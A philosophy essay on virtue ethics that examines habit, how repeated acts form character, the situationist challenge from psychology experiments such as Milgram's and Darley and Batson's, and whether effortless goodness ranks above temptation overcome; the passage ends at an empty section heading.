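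In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguishes a "mere habit" from an intelligent capacity. *Habits in action* (Pollard 2002) identifies four differences in his account. A mere habit takes no care or attention, each performance is a copy of the last, and it produces only one kind of behaviour. People acquire it by drill, as recruits learn to slope arms. An intelligent capacity takes care, improves with use, and shows itself in many different ways. People acquire it through training that develops their own judgement. By this standard, kindness cannot be a mere habit.

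Pollard replies that an act can be automatic and still intelligent. He borrows Nathan Brett's example of a dentist who washes her hands before every appointment. She never asks herself whether to do it, but she does it carefully, could learn to do it better, and varies it as needed. Pollard adds that people control their habits by being ready to step in, much as a driver coasting downhill controls a car he doesn't need to steer. A man who walks to work by habit will take an umbrella if it rains and stay at home if he breaks his leg. This control is also why we can blame people for what they do from habit. An English driver who keeps to the left after leaving the ferry at Calais cannot excuse himself by saying that he always drives on the left.

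On this view Ruth's call is rational because, if there were a good reason not to make it, she would notice that reason and act on it. Pollard does not think she rings *for* a reason, and he rejects the common assumption that all rational acts are acts for reasons. In a 2003 article, *Can Virtuous Actions be Both Habitual and Rational?*, he suggests another solution that keeps the assumption but locates reasons further outside the agent's mind than most philosophers do. According to *On automaticity as a constituent of virtue*, he has even proposed that all properly virtuous acts must be habitual. That goes too far, because a person who has to think hard about how to tell a friend that her novel isn't ready may be showing more kindness than usual.

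Julia Annas agrees that virtuous people often act without deliberating, but she denies that virtue is a habit of this sort. In *Virtue as a skill*, she explains that ancient philosophers compared virtue to a craft because a craftsman understands the principles of his work and can justify what he does. She later contrasts a commuter who barely notices the route he drives every day with a pianist whose fingers move faster than thought but still follow her understanding of the music. Adams (2015), in *Comments on Intelligent Virtue*, takes her point to be that intelligence guides a virtuous act while the agent performs it, even though the agent need not think through each step again.

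The comparison works well for someone like Owen, who understands what helps people. It works less well for Ruth, who is warm and tactful but could not state the principles of warmth or tact. Plenty of skilled people can't explain their skill, and it seems wrong to deny that a grandmother is kind just because she can't say why she always knows when to leave a child alone. Pollard's test is less demanding, since Ruth would only have to notice when something is wrong and respond.

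The act-based view still has to find a motive in Ruth's call. If a good motive must be a feeling or thought that she has as she dials, she has none, and the call is no better than winding a clock. Her kindness would then lie in the first few calls, or begin each week when Mr Lewis picks up the phone. This undervalues much of what decent people do. Kalis and Ometto offer a better answer. If we interrupted Ruth and asked why she was dialling, she could say at once that she was ringing Mr Lewis to see how he was. She has this purpose the whole time she is dialling, even though her attention is elsewhere. People sometimes make up reasons afterwards, and an objector may suspect Ruth of doing so, but what people usually get wrong is the cause of what they did. Ruth is only saying what she is doing and what it is for. Hurka could accept this answer if he allowed a motive to be present without being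 felt.

Owens describes a case that is harder for Hurka. At a party, an author asks Sarah what she thought of a chapter she disliked. The truth will hurt him, embarrass everyone and do nothing for the book. She thinks "I'm no liar" and tactfully tells him that she had reservations. Owens argues that she sees nothing good in this particular act. It makes sense to her because it comes from a habit of truthfulness that she built up through many earlier choices, and she would not let the habit decide for her if she thought truthfulness had no value. If he is right, the value is in the trait and not in the act or its aim. Ross would probably say that Sarah told the truth because she thought it her duty, which he counted as the best of motives. Owens allows that she may feel obliged, but says this feeling only keeps her from reopening the question. He limits his argument to virtues such as truthfulness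 and promise-keeping. With kindness, he thinks, the good of helping someone is enough to make sense of the act.

Habits are also a problem for the dispositional view, because a firm habit can have nothing to do with virtue. Suppose Mr Lewis starts going to his daughter's for supper on Sundays and asks Ruth to ring on Mondays instead. If she forgets once and rings on Sunday, that is a slip. If she keeps ringing his empty house every Sunday and never thinks of Monday, her habit is stable but no longer has much to do with him. Aristotle can say that she has stopped choosing the act for its own sake, and Annas that she has stopped using her intelligence. Both answers are reasonable, but on both, the fault lies in what now moves Ruth to ring, and Hurka would look for it there too.

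## How repeated acts form character

Ruth's Sunday calls began as choices and became a habit. Aristotle thought that repeated choices could also become virtues, which require more than habit. If he was right, people's good character comes partly from things they did before they had it.

### Becoming just by doing just acts

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that nobody is morally virtuous by nature, because training cannot reverse what a thing does by nature. However often someone throws a stone into the air, it still falls. Nature gives people only the capacity for virtue, and they develop it through training. The senses are different, since a baby can see before it looks at anything. Virtues, like crafts, come from practice. In the Standard Ebooks edition, we become "builders by building, and harpers by harping", and just by doing just acts. Aristotle adds that bad practice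 produces bad harpers, so it matters a great deal how children are first trained.

As we saw, Aristotle thinks learners can do what a just person would do before they can do it in the way she does. This is how he explains how anyone can begin to become just, even if only just people act justly. Suppose that when Owen was four, his mother told him to give his sister half of his cake. He gave her what a fair person would have given, but only because his mother insisted.

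That explains how Owen could start becoming just, but not how he could finish. After sharing a hundred slices of cake, he might share reliably but still want all of it, or share only when his mother is in the room. A just person chooses just acts for their own sake, and it is not obvious how repeating the outward act could lead Owen to do that.

### How a learner comes to value good acts

Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, looked to what people enjoy to explain how repeated acts form character. He began with Aristotle's distinction between "the that" and "the because". Someone who has "the that" knows that a certain act is just, and someone who also has "the because" understands why.

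At first, Owen has only his mother's word that sharing is fair. He may believe her, but he also needs her to guide what he does. As he shares, he gradually comes to enjoy it, and Burnyeat thinks this is how he finds out for himself that she was right. Aristotle lists habituation as a way of grasping first truths, alongside perception and induction. We learn that fire is hot by feeling it, and on Burnyeat's reading we learn that sharing is good by doing it until we take pleasure in it. From many separate occasions, Owen picks up a general attitude that no rule such as "always give half" fully captures, so he can see that half is the wrong amount when his sister has had no lunch.

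Owen is not yet virtuous, because he cannot explain what makes these acts fair. That understanding comes last, and it also corrects his judgement in particular cases. Burnyeat thinks Aristotle meant his lectures for people at this stage. They already loved good conduct, and he could give them reasons for it. Someone with a bad upbringing would have lacked the love of good conduct that those reasons explain.

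Pleasure connects the outward act with the motive because a person who enjoys sharing for what it is has begun to do it for its own sake. But this explanation may be circular. To enjoy sharing *because it is fair*, Owen must already care about fairness, which the practice was supposed to teach him. Burnyeat's account can probably avoid this problem if the enjoyment starts with something simpler. Owen might first like seeing his sister pleased, and only later come to like having treated her fairly.

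A harder problem is that many learners don't enjoy good acts at all. A frightened recruit may stand his ground twenty times and hate it every time, and self-controlled people like Victor can do right for years without coming to like it. Aristotle himself says that exercising courage is pleasant only in so far as it achieves its end. He also says that decent young people respond to shame, that most people respond only to fear of punishment, and that those who regret what they have done can still improve. So some moral learning must come through pain, as when a boy snatches a toy and feels awful once his sister cries. Burnyeat's account seems more plausible for fairness and kindness than for courage.

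### What comes first and what is better

Aristotle holds that acts come before traits, even though he ranks traits higher. Owen's first acts of sharing were hardly choices in Aristotle's sense, because his mother had decided for him. But a learner's own choices matter more as he grows up, and an adult who wants to reform has to rely mostly on them. The habitual liar with the notebook has to choose to tell the truth many times before truthfulness becomes a trait he can rely on.

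Aristotle and Hurka could agree about every cause and effect in Owen's life and still disagree about whether goodness lies in his acts or his character. Causing a trait doesn't make an act better than the trait. Owen's grudging gift of cake helped to cause his later kindness and was worth much less. The trait isn't better just because the early acts were a means to it, either. Once Owen is kind, his kindness leads to more kind acts, and by the same reasoning the trait would be only a means to those.

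### After one good act

Experiments can partly test whether acts form traits. If practice works as Aristotle thought, one good act should usually make the next more likely, which psychologists call moral consistency. Some psychologists have argued that the opposite also happens, and that people who have just done something good feel freer to do something bad. They call this moral licensing.

The idea became prominent in 2001 through experiments by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller. They gave some participants a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements. These participants were then more likely than others to say that a hypothetical job would suit a white person better than a black person, or a man better than a woman. One explanation is that good deeds earn people moral credit that offsets later bad deeds. Another is that once people have shown they are not prejudiced, a doubtful choice no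 longer looks like prejudice to them.

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) estimated the average effect at 0.31 standard deviations. That figure now looks too high. In *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, Kuper and Bott corrected earlier results for missing unpublished studies. One method reduced the effect to 0.18 and another to −0.05, which would mean a slight tendency to act consistently with earlier good behavior.

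The earlier reviews had also left out experiments whose authors did not predict licensing. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, included experiments whatever their authors had predicted, which gave them 217 results from 31,242 people. The average effect was 0.04 towards licensing, too small to distinguish from zero. But this average mixes very different experiments:

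- In 67 results, the second act was a bad one, such as cheating. Here there was a licensing effect of 0.25, but it fell to about zero after corrections for missing studies.
- In 37 results, an experimenter asked for a small favour and later for a larger one. Here there was a consistency effect of 0.44, which puts the average person who got the small request ahead of about 67 percent of the comparison group. One correction made this effect slightly larger. In one of these experiments, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood.
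- In the remaining experiments where the second act was a good one, the first act made almost no difference (0.03).

Repeating the original experiments has produced little evidence of licensing. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated one of Monin and Miller's studies with 932 people. They found almost no effect for ethnicity and an effect of 0.38 to 0.50 in the opposite direction for gender. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated a random selection of published experiments with samples two and a half times as large. About 73 percent of the original findings had shown licensing. Of the 25 new findings, two showed licensing (one only marginally), five showed consistency and 18 showed neither. Donnelly's team could repeat only experiments that work online, so licensing might still occur in face-to-face settings.

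Rotella, Jung and colleagues combined 115 experiments in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025) and found more licensing when other people were watching. If licensing depends on an audience, it may have more to do with reputation than with how people see themselves. Someone who did the first good deed partly to look good has less reason to do another once he looks good enough. Aristotle would not expect good deeds done for that reason to do much to form a good character.

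How people think about their good deeds might matter too. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2015) concluded that people tend towards consistency when they connect what they did with their values, and towards licensing when they think concretely about what they have accomplished. This would fit Burnyeat's view that a learner has to see the value in an act. But Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable difference between experiments that drew attention to people's moral identity and experiments about particular behaviour.

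Doing something good probably does not often make people feel freer to do something bad, and helping once seems to make them more willing to help again when asked. This modestly supports Aristotle's view that people become good by repeatedly doing good things. But people who have just said yes may agree again because refusing would be awkward, and we can learn little from two successive requests about how years of practice change a person.

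### Practising a trait for months

Other psychologists have studied whether people can change their own traits over several weeks or months. Most measure the "Big Five": extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience, and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative feelings). Agreeableness overlaps with kindness, but none of the five measures honesty or justice.

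*Volitional personality trait change* (2015) reports two 16-week randomised experiments by Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley. By the end, people who wanted more of a trait tended to report having more of it and doing more of the daily behaviour that goes with it. One of the two training programmes had no effect, but the other, which taught participants to make if-then plans, helped them change. Hudson's later work, as Beautiful Minds' *New Year, New Personality* describes it, suggests that wanting to change is not enough without sustained effort, which is roughly what Aristotle would have predicted.

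In a larger trial, which the University of Zurich announced in 2021, Stieger and colleagues recruited 1,523 adults to test a smartphone coaching app. Those who received the coaching exchanged messages with a chatbot twice a day for three months and did small tasks aimed at one trait. They changed more than the control group in the direction they wanted, and the changes lasted at least three months after the coaching ended. People who knew them also noticed changes, but smaller ones. According to *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?*, about 77 percent of participants wanted to be less prone to negative emotion, more conscientious or more extraverted. Fewer than a quarter had any other goal, including becoming more agreeable, so the trial provides little evidence about moral improvement.

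Two other sets of experiments suggest that the practice itself may not cause such changes. *What Explains Personality Change Intervention Effects?* describes three online studies with 2,094 people, who worked for three months on either improving or accepting themselves. Both groups moved closer to the personality they wanted, but so did the control group.

*Can personality be deliberately changed?* describes the most demanding test, an eight-week online course for 3,434 adults. Each participant chose a "character strength" to develop, which for psychologists can mean curiosity or humour as well as kindness or honesty. The researchers compared the course with a waiting list and with a placebo, a structured activity without the real training. People on the course showed their chosen strength more from moment to moment than either comparison group. But their ratings of the lasting trait rose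 no more than those of the placebo group, and people who knew them saw no difference between any of the groups. Eight weeks of extra practice apparently did not form character, though Aristotle never claimed that it would. Even a simple habit like drinking water after breakfast often takes longer than that to form.

Few experiments target a moral trait. Kemmerly and Jayawickreme had 87 people work on their compassion for five weeks by making if-then plans and reviewing their progress every three days. They said they had become more compassionate, at least in the short term. But they had chosen compassion themselves, and there was no randomised control group, so they may have reported what they hoped for. *Pandora's Box* summarises a four-month study of 467 people, which found that exercises meant to make people more agreeable also reduced narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness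 to manipulate others).

Few people want to work on their morals. Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin found, as Reynolds (2020) reports, that people would rather improve traits with little moral relevance than become more honest, compassionate or fair. People usually want more of the traits they lack, but *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* reports that this is only weakly true of agreeableness and not true of honesty and humility, so people who lack honesty are no keener than anyone else to acquire it. Similarly, Aristotle thought a self-indulgent man is harder to cure because he stands by his choices and so has no regrets.

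### Children with mentors

Aristotle thought that good habits should begin in childhood, under somebody else's direction, before the child could see the point of them. A study of children therefore tests his view better than a study of adults who volunteer for an app. The University of Oxford's *New research reveals mentoring improves children's honesty years later* describes such a study. Johannes Abeler and colleagues randomly assigned some German children from poor backgrounds to a mentoring programme. Years after it ended, the mentored children were significantly more honest than the others.

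This is better evidence than the adult trials that upbringing can change a moral trait, because the children did not select themselves and the effect lasted for years. But it doesn't isolate the effect of repeated acts. A mentor also sets an example, gives a child attention and may be someone the child doesn't want to disappoint. Burnyeat would expect all of this to help, since he thinks a learner needs a trusted adult before learning anything from practice. He would also want to know whether the children had come to value honesty or only become used to telling the truth.

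## Whether people have stable moral traits

Years after the mentoring ended, the German children were more honest on average than the others. We can't tell from that average whether any one of them would be honest at school, at home and in a shop. Aristotle expected that kind of consistency from a just person. In the late 1990s two American philosophers, Gilbert Harman and John Doris, used psychological experiments to argue that few people have it.

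### The situationist argument

Situationism is the claim that features of the situation explain moral behaviour better than broad character traits do, which Doris calls global traits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), a person with a global trait displays it repeatedly in the same kind of situation and across many different kinds. A temperate man, for example, eats moderately at his usual restaurant every week and at home, and drinks moderately at weddings. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lack of Character* adds that good traits tend to go together, so that an honest person is more likely to be compassionate than callous.

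Harman and Doris argue roughly as follows:

1. If most people had virtues or vices that were global traits, suitable experiments would show most people behaving accordingly in many different situations.
2. Suitable experiments do not show this.
3. Therefore, most people do not have such virtues or vices.

They argue that this is a serious problem for Aristotelian ethics, which they think assumes that such traits exist and explain why people behave differently from one another.

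The conclusion is about most people, and Doris accepts that a few may be virtuous. He also accepts "local" traits, which cover only narrow situations. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris 1998) gives the example of a person who reliably helps a stranger pick up dropped papers after finding a coin, but reliably doesn't help when they haven't found one. Harman went further and suggested that there may be no such thing as character.

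### Four sets of experiments

In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal when the children thought nobody would find out. In some tests, children marked their own work after the researchers had secretly recorded their answers. The average correlation between one kind of test and another was only about 0.23, though children were much more consistent when the same temptation came up again. Roger Burton reanalysed the data in 1963 and found a modest tendency for children to be honest or dishonest across different tests.

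Some of the apparent inconsistency may come from how the researchers interpreted the children's behaviour. Sreenivasan argues in *Errors about errors* (2002) that such situations are poor tests of a trait, partly because the child and the researcher may see them differently. A boy who pockets coins left on a table may believe that people are entitled to keep what they find. If so, we learn little from his behaviour about whether he would do something he considered dishonest.

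Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk and walk to another building to record it. Some were to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, and the rest about jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students they were late, told others to go right over, and told the rest they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a shabbily dressed man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned. Of the students with time to spare, 63 percent helped him, compared with 45 percent of the middle group and 10 percent of those told they were late. The students' answers to questionnaires about their religious outlook did not predict who would help.

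The groups were very small. The 10 percent is one student out of ten, and the 63 percent is five out of eight. Of the students whose topic was the Good Samaritan, 53 percent helped, against 29 percent of the others, although the study is also famous for finding that thinking about the parable made no difference. With 40 students, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, but it could also be real.

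Batson and other colleagues ran a similar experiment in 1978. Hurry made participants less likely to help mainly when they believed the experimenter badly needed them. This fits Darley and Batson's earlier suggestion that some of the hurried students were torn between two people relying on them.

Isen and Levin (1972) left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones. As each caller walked away, a woman dropped a folder of papers in the caller's path. Fourteen of the 16 people who had found a dime helped her, but only one of the 25 who had not.

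This result has not held up well. Blevins and Murphy repeated the procedure in 1974 and found no effect. A follow-up experiment used a lost letter instead of dropped papers, and FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Weyant and Clark (1976) could not reproduce its result. People who found a dime posted the letter no more often than people who didn't. Many other studies have found that good moods make people more helpful, so the general idea may be right even if finding a dime doesn't have this effect. In one of them, shoppers near a fragrant bakery or coffee shop were more willing to give change for a dollar than shoppers near a shop with no strong smell.

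Stanley Milgram ran his obedience experiments in 1961 and 1962, mostly at Yale. He told volunteers that they were "teachers" in a study of learning and had to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after each wrong answer. The learner was acting and the shocks were fake. If a volunteer objected, the experimenter replied with set phrases such as "The experiment requires that you continue." In the version philosophers usually cite, the learner complains about his heart, demands to be let out, screams, and finally stops answering. Of 40 volunteers, 26 continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

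Few of the volunteers seem to have found it easy to go on. *Moral Character, Moral Behavior*, a chapter of Doris's 2002 book, describes them sweating, trembling and stuttering as they did. In a later questionnaire, 80 percent said they had been certain or thought it probable that the learner was in pain, which counts against some critics' view that the volunteers saw through the deception.

Milgram ran more than twenty versions, and Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of them, with 740 volunteers. Overall, 43.6 percent went to the end, but the rate varied enormously:

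| What was different | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switch | 37 of 40 |
| The volunteer held the learner's hand to a metal plate | 12 of 40 |
| The experimenter left the room | 9 of 40 |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other "teachers" refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| The volunteer chose the level of shock | 1 of 40 |

These differences show how much the situation mattered. They also weaken the comparison with the dime, because most features in the table are not trivial. Unsurprisingly, people are more willing to hurt a stranger than a friend, and find it easier to refuse after others have refused.

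For ethical reasons, researchers no longer repeat Milgram's whole procedure. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) report that 36 of 40 people in the standard role pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts. In Milgram's version, the learner first demands to be released at about this point, so the result doesn't show how many people would have continued to the end. FORRT's *Behavioral Study of obedience* lists another 2025 replication as successful, with obedience close to Milgram's, and a 2018 virtual-reality version as mixed.

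### From one act to many

Apart from Hartshorne and May, these researchers saw each person act only once. Doris admits that such studies don't directly show whether the same person would behave consistently. He argues indirectly that if situations have such powerful effects, most people will probably behave inconsistently across the many different situations they encounter.

This inference is stronger than it may look, because if 63 percent of all seminarians would help when they had time to spare and 10 percent would help when they were late, then at least 53 percent would help only if they had time to spare. But lasting differences between people could still exist. Hurry might make everyone less helpful while the kindest students remain the most helpful.

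Hartshorne and May's correlation of 0.23 seems to show that even these differences are slight. The American psychologist Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that low correlations between single acts are misleading, because each act depends on many chance factors, which tend to cancel out over time.

Suppose a child's score on each test of honesty has two parts. One is the same on every test, and the other is peculiar to that test and depends on things like how tired she was. If the correlation between any two tests is 0.23, the constant part accounts for 23 percent of the variance (a measure of how much the children's scores differ) and the peculiar part for 77 percent. Now add up ten tests:

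- The constant part becomes ten times as large. Variance increases with the square, so its contribution is 100 × 23 = 2,300.
- The peculiar parts raise the score on some tests and lower it on others. If they are independent of one another, they contribute only 10 × 77 = 770.
- The constant part therefore accounts for 2,300 of 3,070, or about 75 percent.

We should then expect a correlation of about 0.75 between a child's total on these ten tests and her total on ten others. In general, if single acts correlate at *r*, averages over *k* acts correlate at *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With 50 acts in each average, the expected correlation rises to 0.94.

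So Ruth can be much kinder than Ines over the years even though knowing this would help us little in predicting which of them will help tonight. Both facts matter morally. But a stable average is not the same as a virtue, since a girl who cheats on three of every ten tests, year after year, has a stable level of honesty without being honest.

### Consistent averages and consistent patterns

The psychologist William Fleeson proposed in 2001 that a trait is a distribution of behaviour. He asked people several times a day, over two or three weeks, how they were acting at that moment. Most people varied a great deal, being talkative at some times and withdrawn at others, for example. But a person's average behaviour was very similar from one week to another. On this account, situationists are right that traits are a poor guide to how someone will act at a given moment, but their opponents are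 right that people differ consistently in how they act over weeks. However, Fleeson's participants reported their own behaviour, and he studied the Big Five rather than traits such as honesty or justice.

Newer research on honesty also finds lasting differences between people. Heck and colleagues (2018) combined 16 studies in which 5,002 people could win money by lying about something only they could see, such as the roll of a die. People who had described themselves in a questionnaire as more sincere, fair and modest were less likely to cheat. A general description of someone can therefore help predict a single dishonest act, which Hartshorne and May's low correlations might have led us to doubt. Because each person had only one chance to cheat, these studies do not show how the same person behaves in different situations.

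People who know someone also agree, to some extent, about that person's moral character. Helzer and colleagues (2014) asked people to rate themselves on several moral traits and had their friends, relatives and acquaintances rate them too. The raters tended to agree with one another and with the person, which would be surprising if there were no lasting moral differences to notice. But friends may share gossip, and they often see a person in the same few settings. Doris points out that we mostly see even people close to us on a limited range of occasions, so they may look more consistent than they are.

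Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda looked for consistency in how a person's behaviour varies between situations, instead of in its average. With colleagues, they observed children at a summer camp and recorded how aggressive each child was in particular situations, such as being teased by another child or warned by an adult. Two boys might be equally aggressive overall, but one lashes out when teased and the other when warned. Neither is aggressive across all situations, but each has his own "if-then" profile, which may stay the same all summer.

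Mischel and Shoda explain the profiles by what each situation means to the person. A man may become defensive at the office and at the bowling alley because he thinks people are criticising him in both places. An observer who classified situations by location would miss the connection. Some Aristotelians welcome this account because Aristotle also understood a virtue as a way of seeing and responding to what matters in a situation.

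If-then profiles alone don't help Aristotelians much, though. A man who helps only if he has found a dime has such a profile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Doris and Harman could accept most of the theory and still deny that most people are virtuous. An Aristotelian needs a profile in which the "if" is something morally important, such as another person's need.

### Mixed traits and rare virtues

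The philosopher Christian Miller suggests that most people have global traits that are neither virtues nor vices. These "mixed traits" combine good dispositions with bad or indifferent ones. For example, someone may care about strangers in trouble but also strongly fear embarrassment. In one experiment, people heard a woman apparently fall and cry out in the next room. Seventy percent of those who were alone tried to help, compared with only 7 percent of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver think fear of embarrassment explains many results like this. If so, people may be quite consistent in what they care about and fear, even when their behaviour looks erratic.

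Bystanders seem to do better outside the laboratory. Philpot and colleagues (2019) studied security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in 91 percent of them. But on average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened. This is roughly what we would expect if most people had mixed traits.

Defenders of Aristotle most often reply that he never thought virtue was common. He believed that most people respond only to fear of punishment. DePaul argues similarly that the experiments came out much as Plato would have predicted. If full virtue is rare, finding that most people lack it is no objection to Aristotle's account of what virtue is.

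Doris gives two answers to the claim that full virtue is rare. First, the experiments did not demand heroism, only modest acts such as asking a man in a doorway whether he is all right. Second, Aristotelians usually say that a good upbringing can produce virtue, and they use virtue to explain what people do. The rarer they say virtue is, the less plausible it is as a result of good upbringing and the less behavior it can explain. The first answer is not very damaging, since full virtue may be rare even if people also fall short of a modest standard. The second is more serious, but an ideal that few people reach can still guide everyone else.

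Doris also warns that overconfidence in one's own character can be dangerous. When Milgram described his experiment to people and asked how far they would go, none said beyond 300 volts. On his view, a married man who values fidelity, and whose attractive colleague invites him to dinner while his wife is away, would do better to decline than to go and rely on his character. This is good advice, but Aristotle could give it too, since knowing one's own weaknesses and avoiding what brings them out seems to be part of practical wisdom.

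### Trivial causes and good motives

The claim that virtue is rare is a problem for the dispositional view. If an act is virtuous only when it comes from a virtuous character, and almost nobody has one, then almost none of the kind things people do are virtuous acts. Luvisotto and Roessler largely avoid this result by not requiring character to be stable.

Hurka thinks the act-based view completely avoids the situationist objection. Suppose that most people will help someone out of real concern in situation A, but not in situation B, which differs only trivially. In his view, this shows that A leads people to act generously and B does not, which is useful to know because we can try to put people in situations like A. But the acts in A are no less generous for that, since their generosity depends on the desire behind them, not on what caused the desire. The situationists mostly agree. Doris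 thinks we can still call an act courageous because of its motive, and Harman has allowed that virtues might be features of acts instead of character traits.

Whether Hurka is right depends on how the trivial feature affects the motive. Suppose a dime cheers a caller up, and her good mood leads her to notice the woman with the papers, feel for her, and help. Her concern is real and is for the woman, even though the dime led to it. Crisp's gangster similarly felt sorry for a stranger because of her perfume. Most of our good motives probably depend partly on accidents like having slept well, so disqualifying them all would be too strict.

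But the coin might also have changed her motive. Perhaps she picks up the papers because helping is a pleasant way to stay in a good mood. On Hurka's own view, her act is then not generous, though it looks the same. The experimenters counted who helped but did not find out why, and people who do the same thing in an experiment can have quite different motives. *Engaged followership and toxic science* reports that 11 of 46 volunteers in Milgram's experiments said in interviews, without prompting, that they had gone on because they believed the experiment was important.

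The coin's effect may also show how weak a concern is. Suppose that without the dime, the caller would have felt just as sorry for the woman, but a slightly bad mood would have led the caller to walk past. Then her concern was about as weak as that of Arpaly's giver with the credit card by the bed, and on Hurka's view it was worth little. The case is different if, without the dime, the caller would never have noticed that the woman needed help, because she would then have had no concern that could overcome her mood.

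When Darley and Batson interviewed the hurried students in Princeton afterwards, almost all remembered the man as possibly needing help, but many had apparently not realised this as they passed him. Others seemed to have decided not to stop, and they arrived looking anxious.

Badhwar points out in *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue* that almost every ethical theory requires people to act for the right reasons. If people turned out to do most right acts unwittingly for the wrong reason, or for none, almost every theory would have a problem, including Hurka's, at least if he wants to agree with common sense that people often act virtuously. The experiments give us some reason to be less sure of our motives, but they do not show that our motives are usually this bad.

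They also raise the question of whether Ines would have driven her neighbour to hospital if she had been late for work. If she would have rushed out without noticing that the woman was ill, that takes nothing away from what she did. But if she would have noticed, felt just as sorry, and gone to work anyway, her concern was weaker than it looked.

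## Whether effortless goodness is better than temptation overcome

Victor took pleasure in his neighbour's fear but drove her to hospital anyway, so he had more to overcome than anyone else that night. Aristotle would rank him below someone who did the same thing gladly. Others think he deserves more credit because it was hard for him.

*Most people do not "value the struggle"* (McManus, Padilla Fong and colleagues, 2024) describes a more ordinary temptation than Victor's cruel impulses. Two women each find a wallet containing cash and the owner's ID card, and both give the cash back. Gabriella does so despite wanting to steal it and feeling very conflicted, while Katy doesn't want to steal it and feels no conflict.

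### Aristotle's ranking

Aristotle says that a self-controlled person's desires obey reason, while a temperate person's desires agree with it. He adds that nobody would call a man just if he did not enjoy acting justly.

The ranking follows from his view that virtue consists in standing well towards one's passions. Gabriella stands badly towards other people's money as soon as she wants to steal it, whatever she does next. She also has to resist the same temptation every time she finds a wallet, and one day she may fail.

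Yet Aristotle also wrote that "even the good is better when it is harder", and that there is nothing great about resisting weak appetites. These remarks seem to favour Gabriella, but they are compatible with his ranking if what matters is the difficulty of the task, not the person's reluctance to do it. For example, playing a hard sonata well is a greater achievement than playing an easy one well, but the best pianist plays the hard one with ease.

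### Kant's philanthropist

Immanuel Kant's best-known example seems to reverse this ranking. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes people so sympathetic that they enjoy making others happy. He says that their kind acts deserve praise and encouragement but have no true moral worth. He then imagines a philanthropist whose grief is so deep that other people's troubles no longer move him. The man drags himself out of his numbness and helps them purely because it is his duty. Kant says that his act now has genuine moral worth for the first time. He says much the same about a man who is cold by temperament and helps others from duty.

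On a simple reading, the philanthropist's help becomes worth more once he stops caring. The poet Friedrich Schiller mocked this idea in verses where a man who worries that he enjoys helping his friends is told to learn to despise them, and then to do with disgust what duty commands.

Many of Kant's defenders, including the American philosopher Barbara Herman, read the example differently. As long as the philanthropist felt sympathy, nobody could tell whether duty alone would have moved him. Kant removes the sympathy to make the motive of duty visible, though that motive may have been present all along. On this reading, a person can help from duty and be glad to do so, and her gladness doesn't reduce the act's moral worth. Ross, as we saw, thought Kant denied this.

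Herman also explains why Kant gave no moral worth to sympathy on its own. Suppose you see a man late at night struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum. If you are sympathetic, you will want to help him, even though he may be stealing a sculpture. Sympathy leads to the right act only when helping happens to be right, whereas someone who cared about doing right would first ask what he was carrying.

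Kant's later writings fit this reading. In 1797 he wrote that we should cultivate our sympathy, and should not avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons. This would be odd advice if sympathy spoiled the acts it accompanied. He also replied to Schiller that a virtuous person is cheerful. So Kant need not prefer Gabriella to Katy, provided that Katy would have returned the wallet from duty even if she had wanted the money. He still disagrees with Aristotle, who counts being glad to do right as part of being virtuous, because he thinks this gladness is welcome but adds no moral worth.

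### Where the difficulty comes from

In "Virtues and Vices" (1978), Philippa Foot applies to theft her distinction between difficulties that come from circumstances and those that come from character. If poverty makes a man more tempted to steal, he needs more virtue to act honestly. But if he is tempted because he is the sort of person who takes things, his temptation shows that he is not thoroughly honest, since we say of a thoroughly honest person that stealing never entered her head.

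Foot treats Kant's two examples differently. The philanthropist's grief is a misfortune that makes charity harder, so he shows great virtue by helping. The cold man's difficulty is that he doesn't care about other people, and Foot thinks caring about them is part of charity. She does not dismiss what he does from duty, but she thinks someone who helps out of sympathy shows more virtue.

Not every inner difficulty is a fault of character. Foot points out that someone terrified of heights may need courage to do what takes most people none. A compulsive urge to steal is harder to classify. As with a fear of heights, a woman may hate the urge and never have chosen it, but it is still an urge to take other people's property. If we overlook it because she didn't choose it, we may have to overlook Victor's cruel impulses as well.

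Circumstances are also difficult to separate from character because they tempt people through their desires. Suppose Gabriella wants the cash because she is behind with her rent. Her poverty explains the temptation, but another woman with the same debts might not feel it. To decide how much the temptation counts against Gabriella, we would need to know how strongly an honest person in her position would want the money. Foot's distinction is sound, but we can't use it to work that out.

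### When a good person should find it hard

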